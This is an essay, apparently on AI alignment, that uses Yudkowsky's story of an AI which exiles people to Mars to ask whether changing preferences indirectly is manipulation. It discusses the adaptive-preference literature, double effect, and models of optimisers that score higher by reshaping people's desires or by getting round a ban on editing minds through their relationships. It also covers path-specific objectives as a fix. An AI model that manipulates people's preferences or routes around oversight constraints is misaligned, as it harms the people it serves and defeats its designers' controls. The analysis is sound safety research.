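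Suppose on the first night Stephen values life with Helen at 10, life with the verthandi at 7 and life alone on Mars at 2. He chooses Helen when offered all three. When the AI removes that option, he chooses the verthandi. The same ranking explains both choices, so his behaviour gives us no reason to think his values have changed.

This view gives the AI only a partial defense. If Stephen's values are intact, then by those values the AI has left him worse off by 3, and he will regard that as a loss for as long as he holds them. The AI could reply that its job was to make him happy, and that a person may value a life in which he would be less happy. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Stephen's complaint that he is worse off by his own values. Anyone who uses this view to argue that the AI didn't tamper with Stephen's values must accept that it frustrated them.

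### Offering him the way back

To check whether Stephen's values have changed, suppose that after twenty years a ship can take him to Helen, and that she would have him. If he boards it, probably only his options had changed, though he might also go out of duty or to see his daughter. If he declines, his values may have changed. But he may instead have learned that life with the verthandi was always better than the 7 he gave it when the verthandi was five minutes old. Or the twenty years may have changed what each life offers, while he judges lives as he did before.

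Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes rather than tastes. On their theory, people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they ultimately want, such as the enjoyment of music. The cost of producing that enjoyment can change even when shop prices do not, because skill, which they call "consumption capital", grows with use. Their examples of apparent changes in taste include those involving good music, heroin and "close contact with some persons".

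The musical example closely resembles Ruth's case. In their model, the cost to her of a unit of musical enjoyment is the value of an hour of her time divided by the units of enjoyment she gets from an hour's playing, minus the value of the skill that each unit builds for later. If an hour of her evening is worth £10, an hour's playing gives her two units, and the skill is worth £1 a unit, then each unit costs her £4. When the AI offers her evening shifts at £20 an hour, the cost rises to £9, so she plays less. Her skill fades until an hour gives her only one unit, and the cost reaches £19. She sells the violin, though she likes musical enjoyment as much as ever. If the AI now restores her old rota, the cost falls only to £9 because her skill has gone, so she may well not start again, and she would then fail the return test even though her tastes had not changed.

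Stephen's refusal can have the same explanation. Suppose he judges a life with somebody by adding a score for how well she suits him to a score for what they have built up together, such as private jokes and knowing when to leave each other alone. On the first night, Helen scores 4 for fit and 6 for their years together, while the verthandi, whom the AI designed to suit him, scores 7 for fit and nothing for history. Helen leads by 10 to 7. Twenty years later, Helen's 6 has shrunk to 1, because she and Stephen have both changed and each knows only the person the other used to be. The verthandi now scores 5 for history, so she leads by 12 to 5. Stephen stays on Mars because the scores have changed, though his rule for adding them has not.

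On this theory, some features of the AI's plan also make Stephen more likely to adapt. Stigler and Becker argue that people who expect a change to be temporary keep the knowledge and skills that suited the old conditions. When a change is permanent, the young adjust more than the old, partly because they have more years to benefit. The AI told Stephen that the separation would last for decades and that Helen would not wait, and it also stopped his ageing. He therefore has reason to develop the knowledge and skills that suit life on Mars. His neighbours give him another reason. In Stigler and Becker's account of fashion, a person's social standing depends on what everyone else does, so a man who holds out while every neighbour settles down with a verthandi loses standing, even if loyalty is the only unusual thing about his tastes.

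But the theory can describe almost anything this way. Stigler and Becker treat an addict as someone who takes more and more heroin while getting less euphoria from it, and whose taste for euphoria never changes. Advertising, in their view, changes what people believe a product will do for them. They acknowledge that nobody can prove the thesis directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. An economist may find it very useful for predicting what Stephen will choose. But it also fits Edwin's case, because the AI could have given him overnight the ease with his neighbour that normally takes years to build, and removed the ease he had with his wife. Someone who observed only his choices could not tell whether the edit had changed his tastes or his capital. So if the theory implies that resettlement leaves values unchanged, it implies the same about some brain surgery. This helps a defender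 of the equivalence claim more than anyone who wants to excuse the indirect route.

A better test of whether Stephen's values have changed is to ask him about a choice to which his own twenty years on Mars are irrelevant. Suppose another man arrives, newly parted from a wife he loves and with no ties to anyone on Mars, and asks Stephen whether to try to get home. If Stephen tells him to go, Stephen's values are probably much as they were, even though he is staying. If Stephen tells him to forget her, Stephen has either changed his values or learned something. We can tell which, at least roughly, by asking for his reasons. If he names facts that would have persuaded him on his own first night there, he has learned something. If he can say only that vows matter less than people think, and nothing he has seen on Mars bears on that, his values have probably changed.

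He might also be fooling himself. People who can't have something often decide that it wasn't worth having, and they sincerely believe it.

### The fox, the farm labourer and the AI

In *Sour grapes*, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (1982) argued against utilitarians, who judge an arrangement by how far it satisfies people's wants. His example was the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. By the utilitarian measure, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

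Elster contrasts this sort of adaptation with deliberate character planning, in which a person sees that he is frustrated, understands why, and acts on a meta-preference to change his wants. Adaptation is caused by the pain of wanting what one can't get, and it happens without the person noticing. Elster adds that it tends to overshoot and usually leads people to disparage what is out of reach, whereas a planner tries to value what is within reach more. A man in an imperfect marriage may dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he may cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. If Stephen comes to remember Helen mainly for her temper, he has probably adapted. He might instead decide in the third year to make a decent life with the woman who is there, without thinking any worse of Helen.

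Elster also discusses a case closer to Stephen's than the fox is. A farm labourer earns less than he would in a factory but doesn't want to move to the city. The economist Amartya Sen had remarked that such reluctance need not last, since people's preferences about where to live usually come from past experience. Elster distinguishes two ways the labourer might come to prefer the city. If he learns what city life is like, being sent back to the farm won't by itself reverse his preference, and the new preference deserves more weight than the old one because he has tried both. If he has merely got used to the city, he will in time prefer the farm again once he is back there.

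This is a stricter return test than offering Stephen a ship, because it involves living with Helen again and seeing what happens. It is still inconclusive. Elster himself points out that addictions can be irreversible even when no one has learned anything. The test also cannot distinguish habit from consumption capital, since a year with Helen would rebuild what they had and let his life with the verthandi fade.

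But the test does expose a bad argument for moving people. Suppose the labourer prefers whichever place he has lately lived in. Then a planner who justifies moving him to the city by saying that he will come to prefer it could justify moving him back in the same way. Elster concludes that an ordinal utilitarian, who looks only at how people rank their options, would then have no reason to consult preferences at all. A cardinal utilitarian, who thinks satisfaction comes in amounts, can still ask whether the labourer would be more satisfied living in the city and preferring it than living on the farm and preferring that. Yudkowsky's AI seems to reason this way about Mars. It needs to claim only that total satisfaction will be higher, not that Stephen will have learned anything.

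Elster considers letting people try everything first as a way to avoid the problem, but thinks it has a drawback. Someone who spent every second year of childhood in the countryside would be better informed when choosing between town and country, but would have "less substance" as a person. Similarly, if Stephen alternated between Helen and the verthandi for twenty years, he would be an excellent judge of both lives but hardly a husband to either woman.

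Ordinary marriage complicates the charge against the AI. Elster notes that some people marry partly to stop themselves from leaving on a whim. Stephen accepted such a restriction because he loved Helen, whereas on Mars he comes to love the verthandi because the AI has restricted him. That difference is real, but Elster also warns that a restriction someone chose may later keep his preferences from changing when they would have changed if he had been free. After fifteen or twenty years, some of Stephen's love for Helen may itself have been an adjustment to having married her. Anyone who dismisses his love for the verthandi as adaptive should therefore be ready to discount part of his love for Helen.

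### When an adapted preference stops counting

Elster's distinction between adaptation and character planning is intuitive but hard to define. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of it in Elster's work and thinks that none of them succeeds. First, Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process, but character planning presumably has causes too. Second, he says that adaptation is unconscious, but so is getting hungry, and nobody thinks that hunger threatens a person's autonomy. Third, he says that drives shape adapted preferences, while meta-preferences shape planned ones. But Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing has taught her to want to be obedient. She would rather not wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't feel that way. Her meta-preference seems to be the product of oppression, while her reluctance to wash up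 seems to be her own.

Colburn proposes that a preference lacks independence when its explanation has to stay hidden from the person who holds it. The fox can't go on thinking that the grapes are sour if he realises that he thinks so only because he can't reach them. A preference can still be independent if the person merely happens not to know its explanation. Ian doesn't know that the AI chose his neighbour, but if he found out, he might still love her for sitting up with him when he had a fever. He may also believe that his wife never really suited him. If he believes this only because he can't get home, the belief probably won't survive his noticing why he holds it. By this test, the AI may have left Ian's love for his neighbour more independent than his indifference to his wife.

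Colburn also mentions someone who tries to change his own wants, fails, and asks an expert in covert influence to do it for him. Colburn counts this as character planning because the man decided openly to change, even though the method is covert. Stephen could similarly ask for a drug to dull his longing for Helen. That would change his desire directly, but on Colburn's account it could respect his autonomy better than adjusting to Mars without noticing.

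Others have looked for the difference in the preferences themselves. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. The fox still likes ripe grapes, so his dismissal of these grapes fits poorly with his other preferences. Similarly, Stephen might disparage Helen while still admiring in other women everything he once admired in her. Checking for this kind of inconsistency seems a good way to detect a recent adaptation, but it may miss an old one, because twenty years gives Stephen time to bring his other opinions into line. Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, argues more generally that fitting desires to what is possible need not conflict with autonomy or rationality.

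Adaptation mattered to Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum because it can conceal deprivation. Sen drew on a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were generally worse off. Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water. They did not complain until a government programme encouraged them to compare their situation with other people's, and then they protested. Sen concluded that contentment is a poor measure of how well people are doing, and that one should ask what they are able to do and be. Nussbaum went further and listed central capabilities that everyone should have, including being able to move about freely and to love and grieve for other people. In her view, the lack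 of one of these does not become acceptable because a person has stopped minding it.

Serene Khader, who writes about women's empowerment in poor countries, worries that outsiders will use this idea to dismiss what poor women say. A woman may eat last because she has judged that a quarrel with her husband would be worse for her than missing out on food, not because she thinks she deserves less. Her preferences are then sensible but her options are bad, and giving her better options will help her more than correcting her outlook. Khader therefore counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive only if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and she would probably give it up under better conditions and on reflection. Donald Bruckner, a philosopher who defends many adaptive preferences as rational, lets the person judge her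 own preferences. Someone who learns to love hiking because he can't afford to ski has no reason to distrust his new preference if he approves of it on reflection.

These accounts disagree about a Stephen who is content after twenty years and doesn't want to go home.

| Account | An adapted preference loses authority when | Stephen's wish to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | It formed behind the person's back, without learning or deliberate planning | Loses authority unless he chose to make the best of Mars or learned something there |
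| Colburn | Its explanation has to stay hidden from him | Keeps it if he can admit why he gave up on Helen and still want to stay |
| Sen | Someone treats it as proof that a deprived person is doing well | Doesn't show that he is doing well, since he still can't see his daughter |
| Nussbaum | It accepts the lack of a central capability | Can't excuse his confinement to Mars |
| Khader | It conflicts with basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions and would probably change in better ones | Probably keeps it, since his life is a comfortable one |
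| Bruckner | The person doesn't approve of it on reflection | Keeps it if he approves |

Khader's surprising answer makes sense because she was writing about poverty. Mars has good weather and easily gathered food, and the verthandi is devoted to Stephen. Someone looking for deprivation may find little wrong with a comfortable world, even if somebody imposed it. Bruckner's answer faces a different problem, because Mars may have shaped the Stephen who now approves. Whether his approval or his earlier refusal should count is a separate question.

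### When a lottery picks the company

How much relationships shape what people want is partly an empirical question, but it is hard to study because people choose their friends and partners, and usually choose people like themselves. A couple who both love opera may have loved it before they met. Researchers can avoid this problem when someone else assigns people their companions at random.

The economists Michael Kremer and Dan Levy studied students at a large American state university that assigned roommates by lottery. Men whose roommates had drunk alcohol in the year before college earned grades about a quarter of a point lower, on a four-point scale, than men whose roommates had not. For men who had themselves drunk often before college, a roommate who had also drunk often lowered their grades by about two-thirds of a point. The effect persisted after the first roommate assignment and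 may have grown. Women's grades showed no such effect, and a roommate's school grades, test scores and family background did not affect the grades of either sex.

Kremer and Levy thought that these results fitted a change of preferences better than a change in the resources a roommate provides, such as help with coursework. This is reasonable, because if resources explained the results, a clever roommate ought to have helped. But Stigler and Becker could reply that a roommate who drinks makes a night out easier to arrange, because the company is already in the room, and that the friends a student makes on those nights remain after the roommate leaves. The grades show that the students behaved differently, perhaps because they drank more, but not what they valued.

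A Norwegian experiment came closer to measuring values. In *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?* (2021), the economists Gordon Dahl, Andreas Kotsadam and Dan-Olof Rooth studied army recruits. They randomly assigned women to some squads and not to others, and each squad lived and worked together for eight weeks of boot camp. Men in mixed squads were 14 percentage points more likely than men in all-male squads to think that mixed teams performed at least as well as single-sex ones, and 8 points more likely to think that housework should be divided equally. Straight after the camp, they were also more likely to choose military jobs with more women in them.

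Six months later, the differences in attitude had gone. Nor did the researchers find any long-term effect on whether the men chose courses, occupations or workplaces with more women. Leaving the squad amounted to a return test, and on Elster's reasoning it suggests that the men had mostly got used to their surroundings. If they had learned something lasting about women, one would expect more of it to survive. (Eight weeks is a short time, though, and later experience can bury a lesson.)

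Together these studies support a modest version of the claim that relationships shape wants. Companions whom people didn't choose can change what they do, sometimes for years, and what they say they value, at least while they are together. But the eight-point effect falls far short of changing everyone, and neither study tested whether new companions can end an old love. The effects might be larger for somebody who lives with a partner for twenty years, particularly a partner an AI has designed for him, but no randomized study has tested that. The effect in Norway faded after the recruits left their squads at eight weeks. This is less reassuring for Stephen because he stays on Mars with the verthandi, so a preference that lasts only as long as his surroundings do could last for the rest of his life.

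## Whether the optimiser aims at the change or causes it as a side effect

An AI that edits away a man's love aims to remove it, but Yudkowsky's AI, whose goal is happiness, may have expected Stephen's love for Helen to fade without aiming for that. People who judge indirect change more mildly may partly be responding to this difference, since indirect changes, such as those caused by a new job or a new town, are often unintended.

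Whether an optimiser changes someone's desires directly is a separate question from whether it aims to change them. A doctor who prescribes a heart drug, knowing it will dull the patient's feelings for his wife, changes him directly without aiming to. An AI that finds an attractive tenant for the house next door to a couple, in order to end their marriage, changes the husband indirectly and on purpose. The equivalence claim compares direct and indirect changes made with the same aim, so someone can accept it and still think a change the AI merely foresees is less bad than one it intends.

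### Harm foreseen and harm intended

The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, supports that thought. It holds that someone may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. In the usual example, one bomber pilot kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight, while another bombs a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Many people condemn only the first pilot.

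The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a traditional version of the doctrine with four conditions. The act must be good or indifferent, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect. Deporting half of humanity to Mars plainly fails the first condition. If the AI had instead found an innocent way to bring Stephen and the verthandi together, the only harm left to judge would be the fading of his love for Helen.

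Whether the AI uses that harm as a means depends on how Stephen becomes happy. If he would be happy with the verthandi even if he never stopped loving Helen, the plan doesn't need his love to fade, and the fading is a side effect. If he would pine until he stopped loving her, the plan needs his love to end, and its ending is a means. The AI predicts that people will be considerably happier starting in about a week, which is probably too soon for Stephen to have got over his wife. This suggests that the fading is a side effect, at least at first. The story doesn't make clear what his happiness would depend on ten years later.

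Critics of the doctrine think such tests often fail, because some harms are so close to an agent's means that calling them unintended seems artificial. They call this the problem of closeness. An AI that wants Stephen to be content in a life without Helen might claim that it only foresees, and doesn't intend, that he will stop longing for her, but his contentment and the end of his longing are nearly the same thing. According to the encyclopedia, no clear solution has emerged.

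The philosopher Warren Quinn tried to save what was right in the doctrine by asking whether an agent deliberately involves someone in something because that involvement serves the agent's purpose, and whether the person is harmed through it. Quinn called this "direct agency", but "direct" here doesn't refer to whether a change passes through what a person perceives. The AI deliberately settles Stephen with the verthandi because living with her will make him happy, and living with her wears away his love. On Quinn's version, the AI therefore needs a stronger justification than it would for an ordinary side effect, even if it never wanted the love to fade. It would also need that stronger justification for an edit.

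Readers' sense of what the AI intended may also be unreliable. Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. A reader who is sure the AI meant to end the Grasses' marriage may be sure because the plan appals him. In that case, he can't use the AI's intention to explain why the plan is wrong.

Even if the fading is a side effect, the doctrine does not excuse an AI that gives it no weight. Michael Walzer argued that people who knowingly cause harm as a side effect must accept some sacrifice or risk to reduce it, and the encyclopedia treats some such requirement as part of any plausible version of the doctrine. The second pilot might have to fly lower, or wait until the night shift has gone home. Yudkowsky's AI could have given Stephen a radio. But if its goal gives no weight to his love for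 Helen, it will leave out the radio whenever doing so makes people even slightly happier. An optimiser that gives a harm no weight will reduce it only by luck, which does not meet Walzer's requirement.

The aim still affects what the AI does next. Suppose that Stephen is content after five years but still loves Helen. An AI that wanted his love to end would try something else, perhaps a better-matched partner or news that Helen had remarried. An AI that had only expected the love to end would leave him alone. That is an advantage for Stephen, but he can't rely on it. If missing Helen ever makes him unhappy, an AI that maximises happiness will have a reason to aim at ending his love for her, which had been only an expected side effect.

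### Indifference as a kind of manipulation

The account of manipulation that seemed to suit this AI best describes manipulators by what they fail to care about. In *(Online) Manipulation* (2021), the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that someone manipulates another person when he uses some method to get her to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons she has to do so. So a salesman who correctly believes that a car would suit his customer still manipulates her if he appeals to her pride and would have done so whether or not it helped her see why the car suits her.

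In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) renamed this the indifference view, because "careless" had made people think of laziness, and a manipulator may plan very carefully. He also stopped requiring an intention. An influence now counts if its function is to affect people, as the function of a video site's recommendations is to keep them watching. The site picks whichever video will hold a viewer's attention, whether or not the viewer has reason to watch it. Klenk thinks a politician also manipulates voters if she gives them sound arguments only because such arguments win votes, an example he borrows from Moti Gorin.

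Ian's case resembles the politician's. Ian's neighbour gave him real reasons to love her, but the AI would have sent a flatterer with nothing to recommend her if she had been more likely to succeed. It showed the same disregard for whether Edwin would see any reason to love his neighbour when it edited his brain. On Klenk's account, both changes are therefore manipulation for the same reason. This supports the equivalence claim in the sense that the two acts share a feature that might make them wrong.

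Klenk uses the word "manipulation" neutrally, so calling acts manipulative doesn't show that they are wrong, or equally wrong. Parents often get small children to put on their shoes without revealing any reasons, and he suspects that this kind of manipulation is often permissible. One objection is that his definition covers a great deal of ordinary selling. He replies that not everything manipulative is objectionable overall. That is consistent, but then something other than manipulation must explain why the AI's conduct is so much worse than a shop assistant's.

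Klenk's account also has an awkward result in Stephen's case. It implies that the AI manipulates Stephen into happiness, because the AI aims to make him happy without caring whether he sees reasons to be. But if his love for Helen fades as a side effect, the AI doesn't manipulate him out of it, because it doesn't aim to end it. Klenk's manipulator is indifferent to how he gets his result, but the indifference that frightens readers of the story is broader. The AI does not care what happens to anything outside its goal, including Stephen's marriage.

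### How people judge someone else's hidden plan

The psychologists Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), tested whether a manipulator's intentions affect how people judge the person he manipulates. In their first study, 78 Americans read about a government that destroys farm machinery and food stores. Starving industrial workers hear that a village across the border has plenty of food, raid it and kill innocent people. In one version, the government causes the shortage to provoke the raid and start a war. In the other, it does so by mistake while attempting an economic programme. The workers never learn the government's intentions, so they face the same situation in both versions.

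A second study, with 334 people, made the difference much smaller. In both versions, the government deliberately caused the shortage and wanted the workers to attack a village called Shaki. The workers attacked Shaki in one version and a different village in the other. The table shows how strongly people agreed, on average, that each party deserved blame.

| What people read | Blame for the workers | Blame for the government |
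|---|---|---|
| The government planned the shortage and the raid | 4.35 | 6.27 |
| The government caused the shortage by mistake | 5.32 | 5.05 |
| The workers attacked the village the government had chosen | 3.89 | 6.05 |
| The workers attacked a different village | 4.27 | 6.01 |

People blamed the workers less when the raid matched the government's plan. The effect in the second study is small, but any effect is striking, since the workers did the same thing for the same reason in both versions. Blame probably didn't shift from the workers to the government, because people blamed the government about equally in both versions.

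Phillips and Shaw think that a matching intention leads people to see the manipulator as having made the other person act. They asked 123 people whether the government had made or caused the workers to attack, and agreement averaged 5.02 if the government had planned the raid and 3.98 if it hadn't. This gap statistically accounted for part of the difference in blame. In two further studies with four new stories, answers about causation again accounted for the reduced blame, while ratings of how badly the manipulator had behaved did not. A final study tested whether people had merely imagined that the deliberate shortage put the workers under more pressure, and Phillips and Shaw concluded that this did not explain the results.

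These results suggest that, if Stephen eventually broke his vow, people who thought the AI had planned the betrayal would probably blame him less than people who thought it had planned only his happiness, even though the verthandi, the loneliness and the decades of separation would be the same. That difference looks hard to justify as a judgement about Stephen, since he has the same opportunities to resist in both cases. But people may be responding to a real difference in the AI, because a planner who wants a particular result would usually have found another way to get it if the first had failed.

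The experiments are less informative about whether causing something knowingly is as bad as causing it intentionally. When the government in the first study did not intend the raid, it also did not know the raid would happen. In the second study, it did not know the workers would choose the other village. Each comparison therefore changes what the government foresaw as well as what it wanted. Yudkowsky's AI foresees everything, so the most useful case would be a government that wants only its economic programme but goes ahead knowing that it will cause the raid. Phillips and Shaw did not test that case. They also asked about a violent act, not a change in what the workers wanted.

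### How changing a preference comes to score higher than serving it

An optimiser can treat someone's preferences as a means without a human-like intention to do so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models how this can happen when nobody has told the system to influence anyone.

Engineers often describe a system's task as a series of steps. At each step the world is in some state, the system acts, and a reward function assigns a score to what happened. The system looks for the way of acting, or policy, that gives the highest total. In the standard version, the reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it change. They add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, which includes his preferences, beliefs and moods, and they give each θ its own reward function. The system's action affects both the next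 state of the world and the next θ. If the designers tell the system to maximise the person's satisfaction at each moment, the total is

R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + …

where each term scores that step by the preferences the person has at that step. The system can raise the total by acting well according to the person's present preferences. It can also raise it by moving the person to preferences that are easier to satisfy.

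Suppose a scheduling system plans two seasons of Ruth's evenings and scores each season by how satisfied she is with it at the time. It can leave her evenings free for music or fill them with well-paid shifts. While she loves the violin, a season of music scores 6 and a season of shifts scores 2. But a season of shifts also makes her stop caring about the violin, and after that another season of shifts scores 11.

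| Plan | First season | Second season | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, then music | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Music, then shifts | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Shifts, then shifts | 2 | 11 | 13 |

The system assigns her shifts. Nobody asked it to change her tastes, and it may have no concept of a taste. It chose the plan with the bad first season because that plan has the higher total. If her original preferences were used throughout, the plan would score 2 + 2 = 4, compared with 12 for music. Whether those preferences should be the standard is a further question, but the system can choose the plan without anyone having considered that question.

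We can also test whether the change is a means by asking what the system would have chosen if Ruth's preferences had stayed the same. Shifts would have scored 4, and it would have chosen music. It chooses shifts only because they change her preferences, so the change is a means in the sense that matters for the doctrine of double effect, whether or not machines have intentions.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a man called Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories. The first one scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him two breaks even and showing him three comes out 100 ahead. They also prove a more general result for worlds with two possible reward functions, where the system can move the person from the first to the second but not back. If the best long-run average score is higher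 after the change than without it, a system that maximises satisfaction of the desires the person has at each moment will always make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

A patient optimiser has reason to change people even when the gap between the averages is too small for any human schemer to bother with. In Ruth's case, the system gets 4 points less from the first season of shifts than it would from music. If she later gave each season of shifts 6.1 instead of 11, the system would gain only a tenth of a point a season more than with music, but it would still make up the loss after forty more seasons.

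Limiting the system to planning one season ahead would protect Ruth, because it would then compare 6 with 2 and leave her evenings free. But a shorter planning horizon can make other kinds of influence worse. Carroll and colleagues describe a site that can show its users misleading headlines, which attract clicks at first but later leave users disillusioned. A system that looks one step ahead always shows these headlines, while one that plans further ahead does not.

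Examining the people an AI produces may not reveal whether it is engineering their values. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a short essay about an AI told to satisfy human preferences, considers a test that slightly changes how the AI scores different values. If the AI is engineering people to have the values that are easiest to satisfy, this change should make it produce people with quite different values. An honest process of learning what people want shouldn't be so sensitive. But the AI could instead turn people into yes-men who agree to whatever it suggests. Yes-men suit an AI with almost any scoring rule, so small changes to the rule would make no difference and the test would not detect the manipulation.

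### Why a ban on touching minds fails

The programmer in Yudkowsky's story tried to prevent this by forbidding the AI to tamper with minds. A causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, shows what he left out.

```
action ───────────────────────► preference ───► score
action ───► relationships ────► preference
```

In the diagram, the upper arrow from action to preference represents editing a person's preferences directly. The lower path represents changing them through the people around that person. A ban on editing minds directly removes only the upper arrow, so the optimiser could still change preferences by the lower path.

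The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives definitions that let us measure how much of a change travels along each route. One compares a plan with doing nothing. The natural direct effect is how much the preference would change if the AI carried out the plan but the person's relationships stayed as they would have been had it done nothing. The natural indirect effect is how much it would change if the AI did nothing to him directly but his relationships became what the plan would have made them. If x is the plan, x* is doing nothing, Z is the state of his relationships and Y is his preference, then

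direct effect = E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*)]

indirect effect = E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*)]

where E means the average over cases. In a linear model, where causes simply add up, the two effects sum to the total. The direct effect is the strength of the direct arrow, and one finds the indirect effect by multiplying the strengths of the arrows along the path.

Suppose an AI has 10 units of effort to spend on shifting a man's love from his wife to his neighbour, and it scores one point for each point of shift. Each unit spent on editing his preference directly shifts it by 3 points. Each unit spent on his social life changes his relationships by 2 points, and each of those points shifts his preference by 1, so the indirect path shifts it by 2 points per unit. If the AI spends e units on editing and m on his social life, the total shift is 3e + 2m. With no restrictions, it spends all 10 units on editing.

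Now the designers subtract one point from the score for every point of direct effect.

| How the AI spends its effort | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total shift | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on editing | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 on editing, 6 on relationships | 12 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| 10 on relationships | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The penalty reverses the ranking of the plans, so the AI stops editing and spends all its effort on the man's relationships. He still undergoes two-thirds of the original change, even though the direct effect falls from 30 to nothing and anyone checking for tampering would call the penalty a complete success. A smaller penalty would do the same if it exceeded a third of a point for each point of direct effect, because editing would then score less than 2 points a unit. A much larger penalty would not reduce the change any further.

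The ban protects Stephen only to the extent that the AI is worse at arranging lives than at editing brains. It would cut the shift from 30 points to 5 if the indirect path yielded half a point a unit, but would not reduce it at all if that path yielded 3 points a unit. The AI in the story is superb at arranging lives, so the ban does little to protect him. The ban can also add to the harm, because it gives the AI a reason to uproot other people whom an edit would have left alone.

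Discrimination law makes a similar distinction. As Pearl explains, American courts ask whether an employer would have made the same decision if the applicant had been of another sex or race and everything else had been the same. That question concerns only the direct effect. If sex affects which qualifications people obtain, and qualifications affect who gets the job, the employer isn't held responsible for that indirect effect. There may be good reasons for this, since employers often didn't cause the indirect effect, but the AI creates the indirect path itself.

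Real minds are unlikely to be linear, so a penalty on the direct effect can also miss some edits. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he is also taking a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on him, because it does nothing when his aspirin stays at its usual level of none. Suppose, similarly, that a plan makes a small edit that leaves a man unusually responsive to company, and then gives him new company. Neither would change anything alone, but together they end his marriage. The plan's direct and indirect effects are both zero, so the penalty would miss the edit. Yudkowsky's AI may have done something like this when it increased Stephen's bodily capacity for pleasure and then introduced him to the verthandi.

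### Removing the reward for every route

Both routes pass through the preference before they reach the score, so one can cut the graph there instead. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose training a system so that it gains nothing from changing "delicate" parts of the world, however it changes them. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs. Few people would trust a company to write down which beliefs its users ought to have, so Farquhar and colleagues would rather give the system no reason to push beliefs in any direction.

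In a causal graph, a system has an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from the system's action, through that thing, to its score. Ordinary training rewards the system for every effect its action has on the score. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that don't pass through the person's preferences. The designers choose a default action, estimate what the person's preferences would have been under it, and score every plan as if the person had those preferences. The system then cannot improve its score by changing the person's actual preferences.

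For Ruth, the default might be her old rota, under which she goes on loving the violin. The system must then score both seasons of shifts by the preferences of a violin lover, which gives 2 + 2 = 4. Music scores 12, so the system leaves her evenings free. In the example of the 10 units, the AI now gains nothing by shifting the man's love, so it has no reason to edit him or rearrange his friends. The designers don't need to define tampering or list the ways one person can influence another.

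Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns it 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a man is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary optimiser pushes him in and takes the short way. A robot with a path-specific objective, which scores its plans as if the man were still on the path, would gain no points by pushing him in, so it goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, though, it takes the short way.

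The method stops the robot from using the man as a means, but does not give it the goal of keeping him out of the river. Farquhar and colleagues say such a system does not intend to affect the delicate part, which they distinguish from trying to leave it unchanged. In terms of double effect, the method ensures that a bad change is not the agent's means, but does not make the agent keep side effects small. It also removes the aim that Klenk's definition of manipulation requires, at least for the delicate part, without making the system more attentive to people's reasons.

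### What the repair costs

The designers need a causal model, so they have to decide which variables exist, which affect which, and which are delicate. The last is a moral decision. They also have to observe, or at least estimate, preferences. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't reveal how much of an effect travels along the permitted paths, because that requires knowing what would have happened if an action had influenced one thing and not another. Farquhar and colleagues say designers can calculate this in a simulation or approximate it with further assumptions. A game is easy enough to simulate, but simulating a marriage over twenty years, with and without a new neighbour, is about as hard as anything Yudkowsky's AI does.

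If designers can't simulate the default, they can use a rule of thumb for how preferences normally drift, or freeze the preferences people have now. Freezing is simplest, but it accepts any changes that have already happened. If one system has worn away Ruth's love of the violin as a side effect, a second system that freezes her preferences will take her not missing it as the starting point, much as the robot makes use of a man who fell into the river by himself.

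The method also permits change as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method makes a system safe only if the delicate thing is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. A person's politics may be fairly stable, since many sides already try to persuade people. But if the articles that most interest someone also radicalise him, a system could radicalise him merely by trying to interest him. In their simulation of a recommender system, even random recommendations shifted the simulated users' tastes, because the users came to like whatever they saw.

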